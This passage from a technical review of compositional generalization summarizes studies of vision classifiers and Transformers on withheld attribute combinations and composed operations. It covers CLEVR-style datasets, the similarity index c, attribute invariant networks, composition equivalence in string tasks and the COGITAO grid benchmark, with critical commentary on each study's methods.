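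One of their three test worlds, CLEVRTex, has 192 combinations of shape, size and material, and its surfaces are more varied than CLEVR's. They withheld 20% of the combinations and trained models on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total, always with 40,000 images. The Transformer answers each question with a label. Using image vectors from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, it scored 85.4% on the withheld combinations after training on 80% of the total, 70.3% after training on 40%, and 55.4% after training on 20%. Accuracy on the combinations seen in training rose as their number fell, because the model had fewer to learn.

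The Transformer that received the true properties scored almost 100% after the most varied training but only about 80% after the least varied. Since it did not have to recognize anything in an image, at least part of the difficulty must come from learning to use new combinations. The gap between its scores and those of the image-based model shows how much difficulty the images add.

Kapl and colleagues also tried object-centric representations, which summarize an image with about one vector per object. These raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.1% for a small question-answering Transformer trained on 40% of the combinations, but by only 0.1 points for a larger one trained on 20%. Increasing the variety of the training images helped more reliably. Nearly all models did at least as well on withheld combinations after training on about 16,000 images from the most varied set as after training on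 40,000 from the next most varied set.

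## Image classifiers and withheld combinations of attributes

An image classifier receives only a picture, whereas the models in the CLEVR experiments also received text. It outputs one label for each attribute of the object, such as "small", "red" and "cube", so it doesn't have to parse a sentence or generate a sequence. Vision Transformers trained from scratch still do badly on withheld combinations of attributes. In the largest study, one such model scored at least 90% on the in-distribution test for all six datasets, but 35% or less on the strictest test of new combinations for five of the six.

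### The similarity index

Some withheld combinations are closer to the training data than others. A classifier that has to label a huge yellow star may have trained on huge yellow circles, or on nothing closer than huge red circles. Camposampiero and colleagues measure this closeness with the compositional similarity index c. They match each test combination with the training combination that shares the most attribute values with it, and count the shared values. The lowest count in the test set is c.

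If objects have I attributes, c ranges from 0 to I, and lower values make the test harder. At c = 0, some test objects share no attribute values with any training object, so the model has to extrapolate to values it has never seen. At c = I, every test combination also occurs in training, so the test is in-distribution. Tests of systematic generalization use values of c from 1 to I − 1.

Within that range, c = 1 should be the hardest. Suppose a model has learned "small cube" as a single feature instead of separating size from shape. If it trained on small red cubes, it can still label a small blue cube correctly, so a test with c = 2 would not expose the problem. At c = 1, some pairs of values never occur together in training, so the model has no joint feature for them. Earlier studies used either c = 1 or c = I − 1 under the same name, so their scores are not directly comparable.

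### Making the split

The splitting procedure orders the values of each attribute and marks those above a threshold. For every group of c + 1 attributes, it then moves all objects with marked values on every attribute in the group from the training data to the test set. No remaining training object has more than c marked values, so a test object with only marked values can share at most c of them with any training object. Camposampiero and colleagues call this orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions, because each step cuts a box out of the space of combinations.

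Suppose there are three attributes with four values each, which makes 64 combinations, and the upper two values of each attribute are marked.

| Attribute | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | circle, square | triangle, star |
| Size | tiny, small | large, huge |
| Colour | red, blue | green, yellow |

When c = 2, the only group contains all three attributes. The procedure withholds the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 objects whose three values are all marked, such as the huge yellow star. It keeps huge yellow circles in training because circle is not a marked value.

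For c = 1, there are three groups: shape and size, shape and colour, and size and colour. The procedure withholds every object with at least two marked values, which is 32 of the 64 objects (24 with exactly two and 8 with three). The test set now also includes huge yellow circles, and the training objects closest to a huge yellow star, such as the huge red circle, share only one value with it.

For c = 0, each attribute is its own group. The procedure withholds 56 objects, and no stars remain in the training data.

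These three training sets also differ in size, which would make it hard to tell whether similarity or the amount of data caused a difference in scores. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore mark more values as c rises, aiming to withhold about 40% of the data each time. In the example, marking three values of each attribute at c = 2 would withhold 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 objects, or 42%.

### Scores of vision Transformers

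The study comprises more than 5,000 training runs on CLEVR and five other datasets. Shapes3D shows a solid object in a coloured room, dSprites and I-RAVEN show flat shapes, Cars3D shows rendered cars, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. Most of the networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

The study also tests two kinds of vision Transformer. The original Vision Transformer (ViT) uses image patches as tokens. Swin, a later design, limits attention in each layer to nearby patches. The table gives exact-match scores for the smaller of the study's two Swin models, trained from scratch. The in-distribution scores come from the runs with c = 1.

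| Dataset | Attributes | In-distribution | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 5 | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Cars3D | 3 | 90.5% | 31.1% | 39.9% | – | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 99.9% | 28.0% | 1.9% | – | – | – |
| CLEVR | 4 | 99.9% | 11.8% | 29.2% | 66.7% | – | – |
| dSprites | 4 | 99.9% | 19.0% | 79.1% | 50.1% | – | – |
| MPI3D | 6 | 99.7% | 34.8% | 50.5% | 84.4% | 56.2% | 92.5% |

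Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that accuracy usually rises with c. They attribute this entirely to similarity, arguing that the amount and variety of training data stayed the same. Their list of thresholds casts some doubt on that, because the share of combinations withheld varies with c. On MPI3D, the thresholds withhold about 41% of the combinations at c = 4 but 26% at c = 3 and 29% at c = 5, which could explain the dip in accuracy at c = 4. On CLEVR, they withhold 39% at c = 1 and 19% at c = 3, partly because some attributes have only two or three values.

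The share stays between 37% and 43% on Shapes3D, Cars3D and I-RAVEN, so these datasets allow a cleaner comparison. Swin's accuracy rises with c on Shapes3D and Cars3D but collapses on I-RAVEN. Similarity therefore seems to matter, but c alone does not determine how hard a test is.

The drop on dSprites at c = 3 may have to do with position, which counts as two of the four attributes. Because the researchers had to mark most values to withhold enough data, two of the three shapes appear in training mainly in narrow strips along two edges of the image. Only their smallest versions appear elsewhere. Convolutional networks can more easily recognize a shape in a new place, and one of them, DenseNet-121, scored 100% on this split.

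Camposampiero and colleagues trained a convolutional network for up to 240 times as many steps to see whether it would begin to generalize long after it had memorized the training set. It never did, and in some runs its accuracy on familiar combinations also fell.

### Two attributes at a time

Pair-wise evaluation is a simpler alternative to orthotopic evaluation. It withholds combinations of only two attributes and trains a separate model to predict each pair. Five attributes make ten pairs, so it requires ten models, while orthotopic evaluation requires one. Camposampiero and colleagues ran both for comparison, but they list separate results for the original ViT only for pair-wise evaluation.

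| Dataset | ViT | Small Swin | Best convolutional network | Separate network per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 74.7% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| I-RAVEN | 57.9% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Cars3D | 31.1% | 44.0% | 61.1% | 73.4% |
| MPI3D | 24.3% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| dSprites | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 84.3% |

The comparison somewhat favors the convolutional networks, because the column shows the best of eleven such networks for each dataset. Even so, these results provide no evidence that attention makes an image classifier more systematic.

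Scores were 11.6% lower on average in orthotopic evaluation than in pair-wise evaluation, although in-distribution scores were about the same. This may be because pair-wise evaluation withholds only 10% of the combinations and requires the model to get just two attributes right instead of up to six.

On dSprites, the only pair tested was shape and size. Guessing among three shapes and six sizes would be right about 6% of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the models learned a reliable but wrong rule, like the CLEVR model that failed on withheld pairs of shape and colour. Shape and size were difficult to combine in every dataset that has both. Camposampiero and colleagues suspect that the pair itself is difficult, since almost every kind of network had trouble with it.

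### Separating the attributes by design

The most successful networks in the study have a complete sub-network for each attribute, so a mistake about colour changes only the weights of the colour sub-network. In an ordinary classifier, mistakes about all attributes change the same weights, which makes it easier for the model to learn features that mix colour with shape.

Separate networks are expensive, since they multiply the number of weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs), which separate only the beginning and the end. For attribute i, the output is

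fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(x)))

Here x is the image, hᵢ is a small encoder for that attribute, m is a large network that all attributes share, and gᵢ is a small classifier for that attribute. m processes each encoder's output separately. In the experiments, hᵢ was just the first layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The table compares three versions of this network at c = 1 on four of the datasets.

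| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Across all six datasets, AINs gained 23.4 points on average and added 6% to 16% to the number of weights, whereas separate networks added 300% to 600%. When Camposampiero and colleagues put errors in the labels of 10% of MPI3D's training images and left two attributes unlabelled, an AIN still outscored the small Swin model at c = 1, by 46.8% to 29.6%.

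The design does not guarantee that each encoder ignores the other attributes, because the mathematical result behind it covers only which errors can change which encoder. If most training cubes are blue, the shape encoder can reduce its own errors by using colour. This may be why even completely separate networks got nearly half of CLEVR's withheld combinations wrong. All the AINs were convolutional, so it is not known whether the same change would help a vision Transformer as much.

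### More images or more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh, uses a simpler design with two attributes. Each attribute has n values, and each value appears in k combinations during training. With n = 10 and k = 3, for example, the model trains on 30 of the 100 combinations of digit and colour, and each digit appears in three colours. The researchers can change the number of images, values and combinations separately.

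Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, which are convolutional. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks recognized familiar combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about 78 points when the digits appeared in withheld colours. Accuracy fell much less for other attributes, such as the orientation of a set of made-up shapes, where it fell by only three points.

Using four times as many images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. However, the main version of this experiment used k = 1, where each digit has only one colour, so the labels stay ambiguous no matter how many images there are. More images also did not help when the experiment was repeated on MPI3D with k = 2, which is better evidence.

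Training on more combinations improved accuracy on the withheld ones, which exceeded 90% for most datasets once training covered more than about 75% of all combinations. Accuracy also rose with the number of values when k stayed the same, even though training then covered a smaller share of the combinations. This agrees with the CLEVR experiments, where adding colours helped far more than adding images.

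ViT's results were mixed. On coloured digits, it scored 71.0% when training covered 40% of the combinations, compared with 66.0% for ResNet-50. The two were nearly equal at 80% coverage. On the made-up shapes, ViT scored 66.0% and ResNet-50 scored 80.1%. Doubling the number of images lowered ViT's score to 57.3%.

These scores were calculated more generously than those in Camposampiero and colleagues' study. Uselis and colleagues average the accuracy on the two attributes instead of requiring both to be right. They also keep the version of each model that did best on the withheld combinations during training, to give it the best chance. Camposampiero and colleagues chose the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, which lowered their pair-wise models' scores by about nine points on average compared with the best version.

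### Why two combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also measured how the networks represent combinations. As the variety of combinations grew, a model's vector for an image came closer to a sum of two parts, one for each attribute. They prove that if the vector is exactly such a sum, two training combinations per attribute value can be enough to classify all the others.

The idea is easiest to see with three colours and three shapes.

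| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | withheld |
| Blue | withheld | training | training |
| Green | training | withheld | training |

If every vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, then, as with the red cubes in CLEVR,

red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle

The two square parts cancel, as do the two blue parts, leaving red plus triangle. All three combinations on the right are in the training set. With more values, some of these chains are longer, but they work the same way.

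The general proof treats this as a system of 2n equations, one for each training combination, with 2n unknown parts. It describes the equations as independent, which is not quite right, because adding the same vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves all the sums unchanged. This is harmless, since the sums for withheld combinations don't change either, and requiring the parts of each attribute to add up to zero removes the ambiguity.

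The last step is to build a classifier that identifies the colour part regardless of the shape. This requires the colour and shape parts to point in sufficiently different directions. For 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, 120 of the 3,600 combinations would then be enough.

The arrangement of the combinations matters, not only their number. Suppose red and blue appear only on circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only on triangles and stars. Each value still appears in two combinations, but no chain of combinations connects red to triangles. The split used in the proof avoids this because its combinations form a single ring.

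The theorem also assumes that the vectors for withheld combinations are sums of the same parts, so it explains why such a representation is useful but not how a network could learn one from so few combinations. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained needed far more combinations.

### CLIP and DINO

Large pretrained models might already have such representations. CLIP learned to give similar vectors to a picture and its caption, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. Uselis and colleagues froze both models' weights and trained only a small classifier on their vectors. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on withheld combinations of the made-up shapes, using the large ViT version of each model.

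| Combinations in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear classifier | 68% | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| DINOv2, classifier with two hidden layers | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, linear classifier | 61% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| CLIP, classifier with two hidden layers | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

DINOv2's 95% is well above the 66.0% that a ViT reached when trained from scratch on nearly the same share of combinations. Still, both pretrained models needed many combinations to do well. Uselis and colleagues also classified images by calculating the separate parts from two combinations per value, as in the proof. With this method, CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every dataset, but no model was perfect.

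In Camposampiero and colleagues' study, it did not help to start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train them further. At c = 1, a pretrained ResNet-101 did worse than the same network trained from scratch on all six datasets, scoring 8% against 34% on I-RAVEN, for example. On Cars3D it also did worse on the in-distribution test (67% against 93%), so some of the loss may come from a poor fit to small synthetic images. All their pretrained networks were convolutional and trained on much less data than CLIP or DINOv2, so the two studies do not contradict each other. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, too, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 82% on the made-up shapes, about the same as one trained from scratch.

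A high score from a pretrained model is hard to interpret. The researcher withholds combinations from the small classifier, but CLIP or DINOv2 may have been pretrained on them, just as T5 had probably been pretrained on sentences with "hedgehog" as the object before the COGS test. Vegner and colleagues argue that it is impossible to judge how well such a model generalizes without knowing its training data. The made-up shapes reduce this problem because they were new, but most of the other datasets had been public for years.

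Searching the training data can only partly show which combinations a model has already seen. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images, and found that most pairs, such as "melted apple", were rare or missing. But a pair missing from the captions may still occur in the images, because captions leave out much of what a picture shows. A photograph of a red car, for example, may have the caption "my new car". Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because earlier exposure to the combinations should have made the test easier.

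Even when the training data are known, a test may contain almost no new combinations. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) examines a standard test in which models locate objects in remote-sensing images from descriptions. The 7,500 test queries use 278 combinations of an attribute and a type of object, and all but one, a brown running track ("ground track field"), also appear in training. A model could therefore do well by memorizing combinations.

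In a second paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh argue in the opposite direction from their 2025 theorem, that perfect generalization requires additive vectors. The proof assumes that each attribute has two values and that a linear classifier is trained in the usual way. The training set might contain one starting combination and one variation for each attribute, or 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten attributes. The classifier must label all combinations correctly, and every training set of this kind must lead to the same probabilities. Under these conditions, the vector changes for different attributes must also be at right angles to each other.

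According to the paper, the requirement of identical probabilities is an idealization. CLIP, DINO and a similar model called SigLIP have this structure only partly, and models with more of it tend to be more accurate on unseen combinations.

### Beyond a list of attributes

Vegner and colleagues say that even a perfect score on these tests would be evidence only of weak systematicity. Each attribute always plays the same role, as in the simple table of colours and shapes, and the pictures lack the nested structures that Hadley's next level requires. A stronger test could train a model on filled shapes and a few coloured outlines, while withholding certain colours from the outlines.

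The objection limits what success would mean, but it makes the failures more informative, since the models fall short even at the lowest level. Vegner and colleagues add that it is unclear how Hadley's levels apply to pictures, because images, unlike sentences, have no agreed grammar.

A list of attributes also cannot express which property belongs to which object in a picture of several objects. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) test whether 22 CLIP-style models, which have separate encoders for pictures and text, can make this distinction. Each of the 1,776 test items has two nearly identical pictures of a realistic scene, each with its own caption. In one pair, the only difference is whether a metal tin is red or blue. The two pictures differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with 97% in earlier tests, where a model might use other differences between the scenes to match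 pictures to captions.

A model passes an item if both correct pairings of picture and caption get higher similarity scores than both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores meet this condition, so a model with random scores would pass one item in six. All 22 models performed at or below chance, although they had done well on earlier tests.

Models can score below chance without reliably matching the wrong pairs. The chance calculation assumes that all orders of the scores are equally likely, but two nearly identical pictures will have similar scores with any caption. If a model scores "a red metal tin" slightly higher than "a blue metal tin" for both pictures, it fails the item. A model that did this every time would score zero.

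The test also measures more than the ability to connect properties with objects. Only 350 items swap a property, such as colour, between two objects, so that both pictures contain the same properties in a different arrangement. The other 1,426 change a single detail, and a model can fail on them simply because that detail has too little effect on its vector for the whole scene.

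## Composing operations on strings and on grid images

When operations such as sorting and filtering are composed, each one works on the result of the one before, whereas an image classifier can label colour and shape separately because neither affects the other. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences. Models that had to give the final result straight away scored nearly 100% in some tests and 0% in others. The high scores came mostly from new sequences that do the same thing as a sequence in the training data. In a similar test with grid images, models scored almost zero on new pairs of operations, though each model had trained on very few pairs.

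### Direct and step-by-step answers

Each input lists the operations in order, followed by one or two strings of six letters. A direct model writes only the final string, while a step-by-step model also writes the string after each operation. Pruthi and colleagues used three-layer decoder-only Transformers for both, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples and scored by exact match.

One version of the test uses six ordinary string operations:

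| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Sort | the letters in alphabetical order |
| Filter | only the vowels, in their original order |
| Mode | the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one if there is a tie) |
| Shift | each letter replaced by the next one, with "z" becoming "a" |
| Concatenate | the second string added to the end of the first |
| Union | the letters of both strings without repeats |

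The other version uses six random codes, each of which always replaces a given letter with the same other letter. Applying several codes in a row is equivalent to applying a single new code, which almost certainly differs from the code produced by any other sequence.

A sequence uses each operation at most once, so there are 30 sequences of two operations and 720 sequences of all six. For each length, Pruthi and colleagues trained models on a random 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. In some runs they also padded every sequence to seven places with an identity operation, which leaves the string unchanged.

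| Operations | Padding | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | none | 0% at every length | nearly 100% |
| Random codes | identity | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| String operations | none | well above zero, especially with four to six operations | nearly 100% |
| String operations | identity | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The direct models that scored 0% still got at least 90% of new strings right when the sequence had appeared in training. Models with 12 layers showed the same pattern.

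With six random codes, a step-by-step model writes six times as many letters as a direct model, so it has more chances to make a mistake and build on it. It still does far better, which suggests that long answers can help a great deal when they contain intermediate results.

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this contrast and suggested a reason for it. A direct model must carry out all the operations in a single pass through its layers. If it has learned to filter in an early layer and sort in a later one, it can filter and then sort, but it needs a second copy of at least one operation to do them in the opposite order. A step-by-step model carries out one operation per pass and can use the same layers each time. Encoder-only models normally answer in one pass, so they have the same limitation as direct models.

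### Composition equivalence

Identity padding helped the direct models because it creates different sequences that compute the same function. If A and B are codes, "A, identity, B" has the same effect as "identity, A, B". With six codes and one identity, there are 5,040 sequences but only 720 different functions, each computed by seven sequences. If the training set is a random 80% of the sequences, the chance that it includes none of a test sequence's six equivalents is about 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000.

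Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if

F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S

All sequences that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. The degree of sharing between a training set and a test set is

δ = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences)

Two sequences of ordinary string operations can be equivalent without any padding, such as "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort". Sorting "pepper" gives "eepppr", whose most frequent letter is "p". In the other order, the mode is "p", and sorting a single letter leaves it unchanged. The two sequences give the same result on every string because sorting does not affect how often a letter occurs.

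For other pairs, the two orders agree only on some strings. Sorting "cab" and then shifting it gives "abc" and then "bcd", while shifting before sorting gives "dbc" and then "bcd". But for "fez", the first order gives "fga" and the second gives "afg", because shifting turns "z" into "a". The two orders agree on all strings without a "z", which make up about 77% of strings of six different letters. A model could therefore learn one order, use it for both, and score about 77% on the order that was missing from its training data.

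### How much direct models depend on equivalence

Pruthi and colleagues ran all 720 sequences of six string operations on 1,000 random inputs to find equivalent sequences. They linked two sequences if their final outputs matched on more than 1% of the inputs, and put all sequences connected by a chain of links in the same class. They then varied how much of the test set shared a class with training sequences.

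| Shared equivalences | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model's accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rises from almost zero to nearly 80%. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same task, shows the same dependence on sharing.

However, the increase is not proportional. The actual score at the halfway point is 10%, whereas a model that got 78% of the shared sequences right and none of the others would score 39%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a shared class is necessary but not sufficient for direct models, and that small classes are especially hard. With random codes, a direct model had to train on four or five of the seven equivalent sequences in a class before it could handle the rest.

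The 1% threshold is very low, so they repeated the experiment with higher ones in a separate set of runs:

| Minimum agreement to count as equivalent | Accuracy with 0% shared | Accuracy with 100% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With a threshold of 95%, a test sequence can agree with a training sequence on 90% of inputs and still count as new. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the 84% to this kind of overlap, so they prefer the low threshold.

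Hidden overlap is a plausible explanation, but the table does not rule out the alternative that direct models can handle functions moderately different from those in training. One could check by calculating, for each test sequence, the score a model would get by copying the most similar training sequence. That score is 77% for the example with sorting and shifting. Only accuracy above this level would be evidence of composition, and Pruthi and colleagues do not report the comparison.

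The strict split can also remove a particular ending from the training data, because it withholds whole classes of sequences and some classes mostly share an ending. Most sequences in one class end with union or concatenate followed by shift, and most in another end with union followed by concatenate. The experiment with random codes avoids this problem because a random split is enough to keep the functions separate. Its score of exactly 0% is therefore better evidence that direct models have trouble with new functions.

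### Module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues call each operation a module. Module coverage is the extent to which the training data show each module in the places and next to the neighbours it will have in the test. They measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a test distribution p with a training distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if something in the test never occurs in training. For sequences with k places, the two measures are

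D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

D_pair = KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

Tⱼ is the module in position j, and T and T′ are neighbouring modules. D_pair resembles compound divergence, but D_pos adds the absolute position of each module, which CFQ's measure does not include.

Suppose a model trains on sequences with six operations and one identity in random order, so each of the seven modules fills a given place one time in seven. The test sequences have three operations and four identities. A place now holds the identity with a probability of 4/7 and each operation with a probability of 1/14. The divergence is the same for every place, so

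D_pos = 4/7 × log 4 + 6 × 1/14 × log 1/2 ≈ 0.50

using natural logarithms. Changing the number of operations thus also changes the coverage, even though the input always has seven places.

Step-by-step models scored well on new sequences of operations at or near the trained length, but not at lengths further from it. Direct models failed at every new length with random codes, but had some success with string operations near the trained length, where many functions stay the same.

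Pruthi and colleagues also varied coverage while keeping the length fixed. As D_pos rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Relative position encodings made step-by-step models less sensitive to the change, as they had on SCAN's length split. Stronger bias also left fewer distinct sequences in the training set (50 instead of 360 at the extreme). A control experiment with equally few sequences but no bias showed that the reduced variety caused part of the accuracy loss on string operations.

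Equivalence can also cause errors in step-by-step models. With string operations, but never with random codes, these models sometimes gave the right final string after writing wrong intermediate ones. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore overstate how well a model carries out the steps.

### The earlier experiments

Ramesh and colleagues also used random codes in sequences with five places. Each place had its own four codes plus the identity, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. A step-by-step Transformer with 12 layers handled nearly all of them after training on about 100, whereas a direct model did not generalize even after training on 2,000.

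Even with step-by-step training, the models failed when Ramesh and colleagues moved codes to places where they did not normally occur, unless the training set included some such sequences. Including 100 of them led to only limited success. In Hadley's terms, the models were weakly systematic, because they could recombine codes in their usual places but had difficulty with new places.

The direct model's scores in this study were low but not zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this is because the average probably included training sequences and because identity padding made some test sequences equivalent to training ones. The first reason alone would be enough to explain the scores, since a model that had memorized 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences would score at least 64%.

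The second reason does not fit this experiment very well. Each place has its own codes, so moving an identity does not produce another valid sequence with the same function. The duplicates occur in a different experiment, where all five places share the same four codes, but the models in that experiment worked step by step. Its 3,125 sequences compute only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different functions, one for each way of choosing zero to five codes in order.

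Another result from Ramesh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim that direct models cannot handle new functions. They combined 25 codes with 25 permutations, which rearrange the symbols in a string without changing them. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, a direct model could handle all 625. No two combinations compute the same function, since a string of one repeated symbol reveals the code and other strings then reveal the permutation. The model's success therefore cannot be explained by new combinations being equivalent to ones it was trained on.

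Codes act on a symbol's value and permutations act on its position, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this separation matters. If so, the task is more like labelling colour and shape than applying one code after another. Direct models may be able to combine operations that do not interfere with each other, even when they fail at those that depend on each other's results.

### Predicting the output of programs

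Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, using LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each programming problem. The model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, so they are equivalent even if their code differs.

The researchers picked nine problems with six solutions each. They added four of the six solutions to the fine-tuning data for zero, five or all nine problems, always with 100,000 training examples in total. Accuracy rose substantially as they included more problems, but improved very little on problems they had left out. The pattern was the same when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model had not simply linked names to outputs.

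The experiment is consistent with the results on strings but much less controlled. Solutions to the same problem often share pieces of code as well as computing the same function, so the model may have benefited from practice with similar code. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the length, order or coverage of the operations, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. Accuracy on one function, `minLength`, improved even without equivalent programs in training, perhaps because the training data included a similar function under another name.

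They also assume that Llama was not trained to predict outputs during pretraining, and cite its low score before fine-tuning as support. That score does not show whether the pretraining data included the problems or their solutions, which came from public websites.

### What should count as unseen

Most tests treat a combination of operations as unseen if that exact sequence is missing from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues propose that it should also compute an overall function that no training sequence computes. By this standard, "mode, then sort" is not new to a model trained on "sort, then mode", because the two compute the same function.

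Older tests have the same issue. In SCAN, "jump twice" and "jump and jump" have the same answer, so a random split can put one in training and the other in the test. The "add jump" split avoids this by removing all longer commands with "jump" from training.

The proposal is a sensible addition to the usual conditions, but applying it takes some judgement. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so test designers would have to compare outputs on a sample of inputs and choose a threshold. In the reported results, changing the threshold moved the score on supposedly new functions from 4% to 84%. Old functions in new forms can also be worth testing, because recognizing that two forms are equivalent is a useful ability. But when the new form only adds an identity operation, the model may just need to ignore one token.

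### The same kind of test on grid images

*COGITAO* replaces strings with pictures of coloured objects on a grid. A model receives a grid and a list of transformations and must produce the transformed grid. The 28 transformations fall into ten families. Some move an object by one cell, rotate it by 90 degrees or mirror it. Others crop, pad, duplicate or extend it, change its colour, fill its holes or hollow it out.

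The experiments on new combinations use grids of 20 × 20 cells with two objects. Each experiment involves only three transformations, such as moving up, rotating and mirroring. There are three kinds of split:

- Single transformations and most pairs are in the training set, and one pair is withheld.
- Only pairs are in the training set, and one pair is withheld.
- Single transformations and all pairs are in the training set, and the test uses sequences of three.

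The first two kinds test systematicity and the third tests productivity. The study repeated each kind with five different sets of transformations and trained every model on 100,000 examples.

The grid study compared four small Transformers, each with about a million parameters. The plain vision Transformer treats each cell as a token. The grid Transformer also receives information about rows, columns and objects. The looped Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and learns when to stop. LLaDA, a design borrowed from language models, starts with a fully masked output grid and fills it in over 32 rounds. All four are closer to Pruthi and colleagues' direct models than to the step-by-step ones, because none generates the grid from left to right or produces intermediate grids.

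The table gives the share of grids with every cell correct. "Familiar" stands for the in-distribution test.

| Model | Singles and pairs: familiar | Withheld pair | Pairs only: familiar | Withheld pair | Up to two: familiar | Three transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision Transformer | 16.5% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| Grid Transformer | 59.8% | 0.0% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8.3% |
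| Looped Transformer | 81.0% | 0.1% | 79.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% | 7.2% |
| LLaDA | 44.9% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 7.8% |

The plain Transformer's failures are hard to interpret because it had not mastered the familiar sequences. The looped Transformer had learned most of them, so its drop from about 80% to 0.1% is clearer evidence of a problem with new pairs.

The researchers kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set of new combinations. This should have favoured the out-of-distribution scores and may have lowered the in-distribution ones. Neither ten times as many examples nor models with 25 million parameters improved results on withheld pairs.

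Exact match slightly overstates how completely the models fail. In one experiment on a withheld pair, the grid Transformer got 92% to 94% of all cells right, mostly because the background is easy. On cells that belong to an object, accuracy was only 29% to 46%. In one run, 73% of its answers were exactly what a different sequence from training would have produced. The model seems to have often applied a familiar sequence instead of the one it was given.

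The training data also had little variety. With three transformations and one withheld pair, a model trains on at most 11 different sequences, however many grids it sees. Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step models needed at least 30, and work on SCAN, COGS and image classifiers has found that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of examples. The near-zero scores are good evidence that these models do not generalize from a handful of pairs, but they do not show whether the models would generalize from hundreds.

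In the split for greater depth, the low scores may come partly from poor coverage of positions in training, not only from the extra step. The list of transformations always has four places, with identity tokens in the unused ones. If the padding is always at the same end, the test puts a transformation in a place that held only identities in training.

### Equivalent transformations

Moving an object up and then right has the same result as moving it right and then up. *COGITAO* has no single "move up and right" transformation because it would always equal a sequence of two others. The paper notes that this rule does not stop two different sequences from producing the same grid. For some symmetric objects, for example, mirroring has the same effect as rotating twice.

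Order most clearly makes no difference when an object is rotated in place and moved up, so both orders of that pair were withheld from training. In the other four sets of transformations, only one order was withheld. This is usually harmless because order usually changes the result. For example, cropping the bottom of an object and then rotating it removes a different side than rotating it first and then cropping. Where the two orders are equivalent, training on one would raise scores on the other, so equivalence cannot explain scores of zero.

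It matters more in a later experiment that used only movements. Here the grid Transformer scored between 30% and 51% on the withheld combination. The researchers found that 0% of its answers matched the result of any training sequence. Its correct answers therefore could not have come from a sequence it already knew, so the model did generalize to a new function while answering directly. It may have been able to combine movements along rows and columns because they are separate features, like Ramesh and colleagues' codes and permutations.

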